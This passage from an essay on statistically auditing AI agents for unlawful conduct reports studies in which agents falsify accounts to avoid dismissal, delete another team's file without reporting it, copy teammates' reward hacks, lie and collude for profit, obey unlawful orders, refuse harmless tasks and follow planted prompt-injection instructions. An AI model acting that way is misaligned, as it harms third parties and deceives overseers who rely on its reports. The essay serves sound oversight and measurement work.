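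Sentencing scales account for some of these differences. The US federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer terms for frauds with larger losses, although the terms grow much more slowly than the losses. The guidelines also adjust for factors such as the defendant's criminal record and acceptance of responsibility, which have no clear equivalent for an AI agent.

Damages usually grow in proportion to the loss, which suits a calculation of expected harm. But a failed attempt may cause no loss, so weighting by damages could give the Mythos 5 agent's failed attempt to plant malicious code a weight of zero. Damages can also exceed the loss. In the US, victims of bid-rigging can recover three times what they lost, and copyright owners can claim up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement without proving any loss.

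These scales disagree because they have different purposes. Damages mainly compensate victims, while criminal sentences also reflect blame. Legislatures may set a high maximum penalty to deter an offence that is hard to detect, even if each instance does little harm. An auditor comparing agents can try several scales and see whether the ranking changes. If it does, the report should give the number of violations in each class so readers can apply their own weights.

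Showing such weights to the agent is also risky. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of twelve models, found that stating a penalty can turn a legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favours breaking the law. Some models treated the rule as binding however it was worded, but others broke it when the penalty was low. A scale meant for auditors could therefore make violations more common if a developer copied it into an agent's instructions.

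### The cost of a wrong approval

Severity also affects how strong the evidence for an agent should be. Kaur's rule that costlier wrongful approvals call for stronger evidence comes from comparing expected costs. Deployment has the lower expected cost when

P(unsafe) × cost of wrongful approval ≤ P(safe) × cost of needless delay

Let L be the *loss ratio*, the first cost divided by the second. The rule then says to deploy only if the odds that the agent is unsafe are at most 1/L. If those odds were O before the audit, the result must multiply them by a factor no greater than

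τ = 1/(L × O)

The next table applies this rule to clean audits, starting from even odds. As in Kaur's earlier comparison, an unsafe agent has a violation rate of p and a safe one has half that rate.

| Loss ratio L | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 10,000 | 1,829 | 18,407 | about 184,200 |

An auditor might choose a loss ratio of 10 for late forms and 10,000 for bribery. Raising the ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of cases required, while lowering the threshold violation rate tenfold multiplies it by ten. Certifying a grave class therefore takes many cases mainly because its threshold is so low.

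Good evidence from other sources reduces the number of clean cases required. If the auditor begins with odds of one to ten that the agent is unsafe, a loss ratio of 100 requires only a tenfold reduction, or 4,602 clean cases at p = 0.1%. The loss ratio also depends on who estimates the losses. A developer pays for delay, while the victims of a bribe or fraud are usually other people, so a developer has a reason to choose a lower ratio than a regulator would.

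### Testing grave classes more heavily

Most purchasing tasks offer no opportunity for a grave violation. Suppose bribery and bid-rigging can occur only in tasks that involve sealed bids or public officials, and that such tasks make up 1% of deployment. A grave violation rate of 0.001% over all tasks then means a rate of 0.1% in the sensitive tasks. An auditor who tests only sensitive tasks needs 4,093 clean cases for the grave class instead of 409,433.

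The auditor must correct for this choice when reporting the overall rate. One grave violation in 4,093 sensitive tasks corresponds to about one in 409,000 tasks in deployment. This is the importance weighting described earlier, with severity determining where to sample.

Expected harm can guide how many tests each kind of task gets. To minimize the worst-case bound after a clean audit, the auditor multiplies each kind's share of deployment by the heaviest weight that could arise there, and divides the tests in proportion to these products. With the weights above, the product is 1% × 1,000 = 10 for sensitive tasks and, if serious violations are the worst that can happen in ordinary tasks, 99% × 10 = 9.9 for those. About half of the tests should therefore go to sensitive tasks, which are 1% of the work. In a clean audit of 3,000 tasks, this lowers the bound on expected harm from about 1 to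 about 0.02.

All of these savings depend on grave violations being impossible in ordinary tasks. If they are possible there, 4,093 clean ordinary tasks show only that their rate is below about 0.1%, 100 times the threshold for grave violations. The company can make this assumption more likely to hold by restricting what the agent can do, for example by letting it pay only approved suppliers in ordinary tasks.

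### Whether good conduct can offset a grave crime

A common objection to averages is that they let many small acts of compliance offset a grave crime. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall reliability score, which could otherwise hide the catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But small acts of compliance can also offset a grave crime within a measure of safety itself.

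In the three-class example, an agent at all three thresholds has an expected harm of 0.03, because each class contributes 0.01. If the auditor set the limit at 0.03, an agent with no minor or serious violations could commit grave ones at a rate of 0.003%, three times the threshold for grave violations. Over a million purchases, it could pay 30 bribes instead of 10.

Lowering the limit to 0.01 prevents any class from exceeding its own threshold, but an agent at half of every threshold would then fail because its expected harm is 0.015.

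Some people would reply that bribery should be barred absolutely, because no amount of good conduct should offset a bribe. Enforcing such a bar requires checking every action, since an audit by sampling cannot show that the rate of bribery is zero. Under *MIL-DTL-51400A(EA)*, a US military specification, inspectors check every item for faults that could endanger users and reject the whole batch if they find one. For the purchasing agent, this would mean checking every payment before it goes out.

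The US military's experience shows why officials might still prefer a bar. Richter and Lorber (1994), in *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices*, describe sampling plans that might accept a batch with three defects and reject one with four. These plans gave Congress and the public the impression that the military would knowingly pay for defective goods. In 1987, the Office of the Secretary of Defense ordered fixed defect levels removed from specifications and allowed only sampling plans that accept no defects. It gave little guidance on using these plans, and contractors and inspectors resorted to costly inspection of every item. The Department of Defense later objected in a standard that fixed levels "imply that defects are allowable". A regulator who published a tolerated rate of bribery would probably face the same criticism.

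One answer is that a threshold for approval does not permit any violations. Under the 1989 military standard, an acceptable quality level gave the contractor no right to supply even one defective unit. Similarly, a threshold of 0.001% for grave violations would limit what an audit may leave undetected, but every bribe would remain unlawful. ISO's standard *Combined accept-zero sampling systems and process control procedures for product acceptance* (2005) goes further and calls for suppliers to treat every fault as a reason to improve, rather than treat a permitted level as good enough.

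An auditor can also combine the methods. Any grave violation in the audit would fail the agent, and the class thresholds would determine how many cases the audit needs. The auditor would then use expected harm only to choose between agents that passed.

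## Tests built from written scenarios

The formulas so far assume that an auditor draws test cases at random from a described mix of situations. But researchers who test whether agents obey the law often write their own test cases, choosing situations in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to finish the job.

### Orders that conflict with the law

In May 2026 the Aithos Foundation, which studies how AI systems make decisions, released a test called LARA (Legal Assessment for Real-world Agents). Its ten initial scenarios cover four principles of the GDPR (the EU's privacy law) and six provisions of the EU AI Act. In one, a customer service agent is told to try to sell every customer an upgrade, and an elderly woman contacts it, worried by routine notices from her device. Using her fear to make a sale would break the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people. In another, a team leader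 asks an agent to use workplace messages to judge how engaged the staff are, although the Act bans inferring employees' emotions.

The agent works with simulated tools such as email, calendars and customer records. A second AI model plays the user and makes up the tools' responses. It steers the conversation so that the agent can't reach its objective lawfully, and it can read the agent's reasoning to find a way past a refusal. Three AI judges then compare the full record with the text of the law. Human reviewers, including lawyers, checked the first-round verdicts and agreed with 96.7% of them.

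That round had more than 3,000 runs of twelve models, or about 25 runs per model in each scenario. Aithos has since extended the results to eighteen models, which acted lawfully in 14% to 56% of runs. In the first round, no model passed the scenario with the elderly customer or the one about employees' emotions in any run, so even a model that obeyed the law in all its other runs would have scored only 80%.

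Some of these violations are not unlawful actions in the sense used so far, because the AI Act regulates AI systems and not people. In one scenario, an executive tells an AI assistant to book a dental appointment and hide from the receptionist that it is an AI. A human assistant making the same call would have nothing to disclose. An auditor comparing agents with people would have to exclude these scenarios or count them separately.

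Aithos's follow-up, *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, addresses the objection that nobody had told the agents to follow EU law. Aithos reran the scenarios with instructions that named the jurisdiction, ordered the agent to obey EU law and quoted the relevant provisions. The instructions also gave examples of breaches, including the patterns in the scenarios. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%. The best model reached about 70%, and no open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) exceeded 39%.

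A reader of the follow-up objected that the title suggests agents break the law on their own, when the deployer in these scenarios orders the unlawful act while also telling the agent to obey the law. Another reader replied that such conflicts are realistic, because a legal department might write the rule against breaking EU law and a marketing department might then ask for something that breaks it. This reader added that an agent with enough information should push back. The first reader accepted this but still found the title misleading.

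The reply is a good defence of LARA as a test of law-following AI, which is supposed to refuse unlawful orders from its principal. But the objection still limits what the percentages show, because they measure how often agents carry out instructions that conflict with the law. An agent could often carry out such instructions yet rarely break the law when its instructions are lawful.

Aithos also concludes that deployers cannot rely on instructions to make agents comply with the law. Its results support this for the ten scenarios, but it did not test other controls, such as a separate model that blocks unlawful actions or a person who approves actions before the agent takes them.

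The follow-up also judged the original transcripts against each model developer's usage policies. Claude Opus 4.8 broke Anthropic's policy in 2% of runs, while Grok 4.3 broke its developer's policy in 79%. Nine of the sixteen models broke their developers' policies in most runs. These are uncorrected verdicts from AI judges, and many of the policies set rules for users rather than describe how the model will behave. A breach therefore may not be unlawful, and following the policy is little evidence that a model obeys the law. Opus 4.8 almost never broke Anthropic's policy, yet no model in LARA obeyed EU law in more than 56% of runs.

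### Pressure to break the law without an order

Other experiments give the agent a business goal and let it choose the means. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes research in which agents were told to maximise profit while running a simulated vending machine business for a year. Nobody told them to break the law, but the researchers found a "broad pattern" of misconduct that included lying, concealment and collusion. Collusion between competitors is a crime in many countries, but some lies are legal.

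Losses can create similar pressure. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), four models each acted as a company's financial manager and reported its results to the board. The company made profits for two years, then losses for three. The instructions warned that consecutive losses would lead to the model's dismissal, and indicated that its work might not be fully monitored. All four models reported correctly in the profitable years, so they could do the job. The paper concludes that models can recognise the threat and take malicious actions to survive. A human manager who knowingly gave a board false accounts could be committing fraud.

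A goal alone does not always produce misconduct. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents ran coffee roasting businesses in a simulated market. When the agents' only goal was to maximise net income, the researchers saw no misconduct, and no agent messaged its rival roaster. In separate experiments, the researchers set targets higher than the models had ever reached, such as $20,000 in revenue, and told the agents they would be replaced if they missed them.

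### Requests for fraud and careless leaks

An international network of government bodies that test AI ran a joint exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, covering both deliberate crimes and careless mistakes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two unnamed models on 156 tasks. Each model did every task once in each of nine languages, including English, for 1,404 runs per model.

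Some tasks asked outright for a harmful act, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that could go wrong, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. A third group consisted of deliberate attacks, in which someone had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read.

The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average (33% to 57% across languages), and the smaller one passed 23% (14% to 35%). Not every failure was a violation, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and could fail some tasks by using the tools incorrectly. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended in an execution failure.

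The conduct also varied in how clearly it was unlawful. One task was to move money out of stolen accounts, which would be a crime if a person did it knowingly. Sending a file to the wrong one of two people with the same name might breach privacy law, but would usually be an accident.

With 156 tasks, the margin of error for one model in one language is about eight percentage points either way. The nine language versions are translations of the same 156 tasks, so combining them does not give 1,404 independent tasks. Grading was another source of error, since the AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of runs, depending on the judge and the language. Seah and colleagues say they mainly aimed to learn how to test agents, and gave more weight to patterns of behaviour than to exact figures.

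One such pattern was apparent evaluation awareness: the reviewers noticed at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated. When one task asked for a fake identity and an application for a US social security number, a model carried it out and described the work as a simulation that people should use "responsibly and ethically". Auditors usually worry that agents behave better when they recognise a test, but an agent that thinks nothing is real may also be more willing to do harm.

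### Cheating on ordinary tasks

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios use 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

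| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Five runs of each of 25 scenarios would make 125 runs per model, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Opus 5.5's score is not a multiple of 0.8%, so at least some scenarios probably have several variants, making the total larger. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is still wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%.

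Most of this conduct breaks an instruction or defeats the purpose of the task without breaking a law. For example, an employee who deleted another team's file while clearing space would more likely be reprimanded than prosecuted. In its own tests, UK AISI similarly counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. Some cheating would also be unlawful, such as breaking into another company's computers to find the answers to a test. But an auditor cannot convert a cheating rate into a rate of unlawful actions without reviewing the individual cases.

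### How much a few scenarios can certify

Running a scenario many times gives a precise estimate of what the agent does in it. With 25 runs in each of LARA's ten scenarios, the margin of error for a model's average compliance is at most about six percentage points. This margin covers only chance variation between runs of the same ten scenarios.

Suppose an agent obeys the law in every run of five scenarios and breaks it in every run of the other five. Its measured compliance is 50%, however many times the ten scenarios are run. If they were a random sample of all the kinds of scenario the agent might meet, the 95% confidence interval for the share of kinds in which it obeys the law would run from 19% to 81%.

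A clean result has the same problem. If an agent breaks no laws in ten scenarios, the zero-violation formula still gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of scenario types in which it would break the law. The next table shows what a perfect record on each of the three test sets could establish if the scenarios were a random sample.

| Test | Different scenarios or tasks | Upper bound after a perfect record |
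|---|---|---|
| LARA | 10 | 26% |
| Gray Swan | 25 | 11% |
| Joint exercise | 156 | 1.9% |

Every model cheated at least once. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% means it cheated in at least one of the 25 scenarios. Even if it never cheated in the others, it might cheat at least occasionally in up to about 18% of new scenarios.

If the purchasing agent always or never breaks the law in a given scenario, 3,000 clean runs spread over ten scenarios would likewise give an upper bound of 26%, not 0.1%.

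All of these bounds assume random sampling, and nobody has a complete list of scenario types to draw from. Aithos picked situations to test particular provisions, and much of the joint exercise came from existing benchmarks. Without random sampling, a perfect record on LARA would not support even the 26% figure.

A perfect record would also mean less if developers had trained their models on the scenarios. Aithos publishes its scenarios and transcripts, which lets anyone check its verdicts but makes that training easy. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this.

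### What provoked failures show

The violation rate in ordinary use depends on how often situations like these arise, so a high rate in the scenarios does not show that violations are common in ordinary use. The models in LARA broke the law in 69% of runs on average when they had no special legal instructions. If the purchasing agent behaved the same way, and one task in ten presented a similar conflict, those conflicts alone would produce a violation rate of 6.9%. If one task in 10,000 did, they would produce a rate of about 0.007%, well below the 0.1% threshold.

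Even the 69% may be too high for conflicts that arise naturally, because few real users can read an agent's reasoning and adjust their pressure to match. Aithos says its rates do not generalise to the behaviour it expects in real deployments.

Small changes to a situation can also change the rate a lot. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of the agents cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These figures are precise because they come from thousands of runs, but the overall rate in a real company would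 still depend on how often its agents see one another cheat.

These experiments are better at showing what causes violations. Vaid changed only the label on a cheat from "accepted" to "rejected", and most agents still copied the cheat. A company could learn from this that rejecting a cheat offers little protection if other agents can still see it. Aithos's comparison shows how much legal instructions help in its ten scenarios.

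Comparisons between models are also useful, because every model faces the same scenarios. But the ranking may not carry over to other kinds of conduct. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of planted instructions but cheated more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

A written scenario can also be enough to fail an agent. If an agent breaks the law in all 25 runs of one scenario, an auditor can be 95% confident that it would break the law at least 89% of the time in that situation. Its overall rate would then exceed a threshold of 0.1% if the situation makes up more than about one in 890 of its tasks. A company whose managers regularly ask an agent to judge how engaged their staff are could therefore reject every model in LARA's first round without randomly sampling the agent's other work.

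## Attack campaigns and what they say about ordinary use

In *red-teaming*, people or programs try to make an agent misbehave, and they learn from each failure before trying again. The usual result is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that succeed. This is not an estimate of how often the agent will break the law in ordinary use, because the testers decided how often and how hard to attack, and real users will behave differently.

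### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a month-long public competition that Gray Swan and UK AISI held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models. An attack succeeded if the agent broke the policy it was supposed to follow in a simulated workplace. Some breaches would be unlawful, such as buying a gun for a user identified to the agent as 14. Others would only break a company's rules, so the results are not rates of unlawful actions.

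*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller successor that tested only *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack usually also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply.

| | 2025 competition | Successor |
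|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | about 3.4% | 3.2% |

In the 2025 campaign, participants succeeded repeatedly against every model. In the successor campaign, attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both.

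These averages hide large differences between scenarios. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, so a rate of 0.5% means about 60 successes. The model withstood every attempt in 24 of the 37 scenarios. If the successes had fallen at random across equally tested scenarios, only about seven scenarios would have had none, so the model was fairly weak in some of them.

### From attack success to a deployed rate

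The violation rate in deployment depends on how often each kind of use occurs and how often the agent fails in it:

deployed rate = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + …

Here each s is the share of episodes that belong to one kind of use, and each f is the violation rate within that kind. An attack success rate estimates f for attacks, but red-teaming gives no estimate of s.

Suppose 40% of attacks on the purchasing agent succeed, and the agent never breaks the law otherwise. If attacks make up 1% of its episodes, the deployed rate is 0.4%, or one in 250. If one episode in a million is an attack, the deployed rate is one in 2.5 million. The same test result is therefore compatible with a rate four times the 0.1% threshold and with a rate 2,500 times below it.

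Ordinary use can also cause far more violations than attacks do. If the agent breaks the law in 0.05% of ordinary episodes and one episode in a million is an attack, successful attacks cause fewer than one violation in 1,000. Halving the attack success rate would barely change the deployed violation rate.

Researchers have begun to measure how common attacks are, and the rate varies enormously with what an agent reads. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found hidden text meant to influence AI screening in about 1% of 196,682 real résumés. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) confirmed planted instructions on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion web addresses. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) found 43 hidden attacks among 142.7 million posts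 on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code.

| Material | Share with planted text | Rate per item if 40% succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 250 |
| Web pages | about 1 in 124,000 | 1 in 310,000 |
| GitHub posts | about 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 8.3 million |

The first two shares depend on what counts as an attack. More than 90% of the hidden text in the résumés contained no explicit instructions, so counting only explicit instructions would reduce the résumé share at least tenfold. Site owners who wanted to protect their content from AI systems wrote many of the instructions on the web pages. All three studies looked only for particular kinds of planted text, so they will have missed some attacks.

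For ordinary web pages and GitHub posts, 40% is probably too high. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed real planted instructions in at most 8% of trials. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models, one small model carried out 19% of them. At a 19% rate, about one post in 17 million would cause a violation.

An auditor would still have to convert these rates from items to episodes. An agent that reads 100 web pages in an episode has about 100 times the chance of encountering a planted instruction as an agent that reads one. Attackers also choose their targets, and more than half of the GitHub attacks targeted the agents that projects use to sort and check contributions. An agent doing that work could therefore encounter attacks more often than average.

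The share of episodes that are attacks is often a bigger source of uncertainty than the attack success rate. Raising the success rate from 40% to 100% multiplies the attacks' contribution to the overall violation rate by 2.5, whereas the shares in the table differ by a factor of more than 30,000. If only one episode in a million were an attack, an agent that gave in to every attack would still meet even the 0.001% threshold for grave violations, provided it committed none elsewhere. But a low share may not last, because attackers who discover a weakness will return to it.

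### A campaign as one trial

When an attacker learns from each failure, the attempts are not independent, so 1,000 failed attempts do not count as 1,000 clean cases in the zero-violation formula. Kaur argues that the whole campaign is one trial, however many attempts it contains. A second trial must use a different attacker, or a different random seed for an automated one, and carry nothing over from the first.

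How much a failed campaign shows depends on how often the same campaign would succeed against an unsafe agent (q₁) and against a safe one (q₀). A failure multiplies the odds that the agent is unsafe by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Kaur expresses the result in *bits* of evidence, each of which halves the odds. The table compares tests that found no violation, using illustrative rates rather than measurements from real campaigns.

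| Test | q₁ | q₀ | Bits | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| One campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 9 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 | about 59,000 |
| Five campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 | 7.6 |
| Any number of campaigns | 90% | 90% | 0 | 1 |

For fixed prompts, the rates are per prompt. Matching the single campaign with rates of 90% and 10% would take about 4,400 fixed prompts. Good campaigns can therefore provide evidence about violations too rare for a fixed set of prompts to reveal. But a campaign that succeeds as often against safe agents as against unsafe ones provides no such evidence, however high its success rate. The last three rows have the same q₁, so a published attack success rate against unsafe agents would not distinguish them.

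To estimate q₁, testers need a reference model they already know is unsafe. Kaur writes that AI companies routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attack campaigns succeed against these models. Estimating q₀ is harder because someone must first establish that a model is safe. If testers can show only that q₀ is below some figure, using that figure gives a cautious estimate of the evidence.

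A few reference campaigns leave the success rates very uncertain. Suppose testers run ten campaigns against an unsafe model and succeed in nine, then run ten against a safe model and succeed in one. The observed rates are 90% and 10%, but within the 95% confidence bounds, q₁ could be as low as 61% and q₀ as high as 39%. With those values, a failed campaign would divide the odds that a model is unsafe by only about 1.5, compared with 9 at the observed rates.

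The reference model must also resemble the agents the auditor wants to reject. For the purchasing agent, "unsafe" means a violation rate above 0.1%. A model that accepts every bribe would be easy to catch, so testing it would overstate the chance of catching an agent that accepts one bribe in 500. A skilled attacker might also succeed against both an agent with a 0.2% violation rate in ordinary use and one with a 0.05% rate. An attack campaign that succeeds against both could show that they are open to attack, but not which one meets the threshold.

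Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem. If the audited agent recognises the test and behaves better as a result, but the reference model does not, the campaign will miss more violations than the estimate of q₁ implies.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Developers also use attack success rates to claim that one model is safer than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together justify such a comparison. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. The second, *measurement validity*, is that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

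Chouldechova and colleagues' example of incoherence is an early study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. For each request, the study generated 392 responses with the first method and selected the most promising, but generated only one with the second. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent responses will be harmful. The researchers liken the comparison to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

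Comparing the two public competitions could easily mislead readers in the same way. The 2025 paper's headline rate of 12.7% is successes divided by user sessions, which could each include several attempts. The successor's 3.2% is successes divided by attempts. The rates per attempt were almost equal, so the drop from 12.7% to 3.2% does not mean that agents became four times as resistant. Even the rates per attempt are weak evidence of progress, because the models, scenarios and definition of success all changed.

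Comparisons within one competition are sounder, but they still depend on the choice of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 attacks that had each succeeded against at least one model. Of these, 45% succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest attack success rate in the competition, but more than half succeeded against two other models. Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, at 2.5%.

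Errors by the grader can also create a difference between equally safe systems. The expected attack success rate is

sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine that half of all attacks succeed against each of two systems, and that a grader is 80% accurate on both. If the grader has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on one system, the measured attack success rate is 46%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the other, the measured rate is 60%. The grader's overall accuracy would not reveal that this difference comes from grading errors, so they recommend reporting those errors separately for each system and attack method.

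The test requests can be invalid too. In one older set of ten "harmful" requests about politics, only one was judged to ask for an answer that would clearly violate the policy the set was meant to test.

### Whether red-teaming gives a worst case

Some people treat attack success rates as a worst case because they expect ordinary users to cause fewer violations than motivated experts. Dziemian and colleagues make the narrower claim that their rates are an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice. Their reason is that participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers seldom have.

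Even the narrower claim is doubtful, because a rate per attempt averages over strong and weak attempts. An attacker who has found an attack that works can repeat it and succeed much more often than the average participant. Google's red-teamers try to make their attacks as strong as possible for a related reason. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that weak attacks "do little to inform us" about how susceptible a system is.

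An agent that resists attacks can still commit violations when no one is attacking it, as the newest Gemini models did when they cheated in Gray Swan's tests.

Sceptics reply that an unsuccessful search doesn't establish any bound, because a better attacker might succeed. Recent results strongly support them. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), three weaker attackers never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios with 150 tries each, but a stronger one succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 tries and 34% with its full budget. The zero-violation formula gives an upper bound of 3% for 100 scenarios with no successful attacks. That bound may be correct for the weaker attackers, but it plainly does not apply to the stronger one.

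Fixed tests can understate risk even more. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), eight of 13 models never complied with a harmful request in a set of fixed situations. The same eight complied in 4.4% to 37.0% of runs when a simulated user adapted its requests to their responses. The scenarios and scoring also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. The report cautions that a score of 0.00% in its separate test of planted instructions is "not a zero failure rate" against other attacks.

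Repeated independent campaigns can bound the success rate of similar attackers in similar situations. If Kaur's conditions hold, a failed campaign also lowers the odds that an agent is unsafe. Neither result bounds the success rate of the best undiscovered attack, and extrapolating to it requires further assumptions about rare outcomes.

An auditor can bound the violation rate against any attacker by assuming that every attack succeeds and relying on a limit on how many reach the agent. Suppose the purchasing agent's violation rate in ordinary use is below 0.1%, and the company keeps attacks below 0.01% of episodes by accepting messages only from approved suppliers. The violation rate in deployment is then below about 0.11%, however skilled the attackers are. This bound depends on the company's filter. The auditor would have to test the filter separately, because an attacker might take over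 an approved supplier's account.

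## Estimating rare failures from near-misses and tail models

Some violations are too rare to appear in an audit of any practical size. An auditor can still measure how close the agent came to a violation in the cases it handled lawfully, and extrapolate from the closest ones to estimate how often violations occur. This requires a *tail model*, an assumption about how quickly cases become rarer as they get closer to a violation.

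### The Gumbel-tail method

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known method of this kind for language models. It starts from each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to the query shows the behaviour of interest. For an agent, this would be the share of repeated runs of one task that end in a violation. Tasks with elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a trillion would both look clean in an ordinary audit, but the first is far more likely to produce a violation.

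The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and pair each with the share of test queries that scored at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score represents roughly the top 0.1% and the second highest the top 0.2%.
4. Fit a straight line relating the logarithm of that share to the score.
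5. Extend the line to rarer queries than the test contained, and convert the scores back to probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which the line is approximately straight.

Suppose a test shows that the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. Two points are enough to draw a line:

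| Queries | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

Each time queries become ten times rarer, the score rises by about 0.41, so −ln p shrinks by a third. The worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

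A violation rate is an average over all queries, so that 1.7% is not a violation rate. If the same line held for every query, the average would be about 1.3 in a million. An agent doing a million tasks would then have about a 74% chance of at least one violation, and 92% of the expected violations would come from the riskiest 0.1% of tasks. A clean audit of 3,000 tasks gives an upper bound of 0.1%, about 750 times the estimated average. That estimate depends on the line continuing far beyond the data.

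It also depends on measuring very small probabilities. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling by choosing one harmful sentence and calculating the model's probability of producing it, which takes a single pass through the model. An agent can break the law through many sequences of actions, so an auditor usually has no single output whose probability can be calculated this way. Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of runs of that one task.

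### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They based forecasts on 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. The alternative method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which assumes that −ln p has a log-normal distribution.

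For the worst query, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while the log-normal forecast was too low 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The average error for the worst query was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. An auditor also cannot treat the forecast as an upper confidence bound, because a 34% chance of being too low exceeds the usual 5% limit on error.

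Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given elicitation probability had an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with more than three for the log-normal method. Jones and colleagues also tested for misaligned choices, such as seeking power, by giving a model multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Forecasts of how many instructions would lead to such choices had an average error of about one order of magnitude, compared with four for the log-normal method.

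All these tests assume that the evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only the effect of more queries, not the changes in their mix discussed earlier. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much.

### Making rare failures common enough to count

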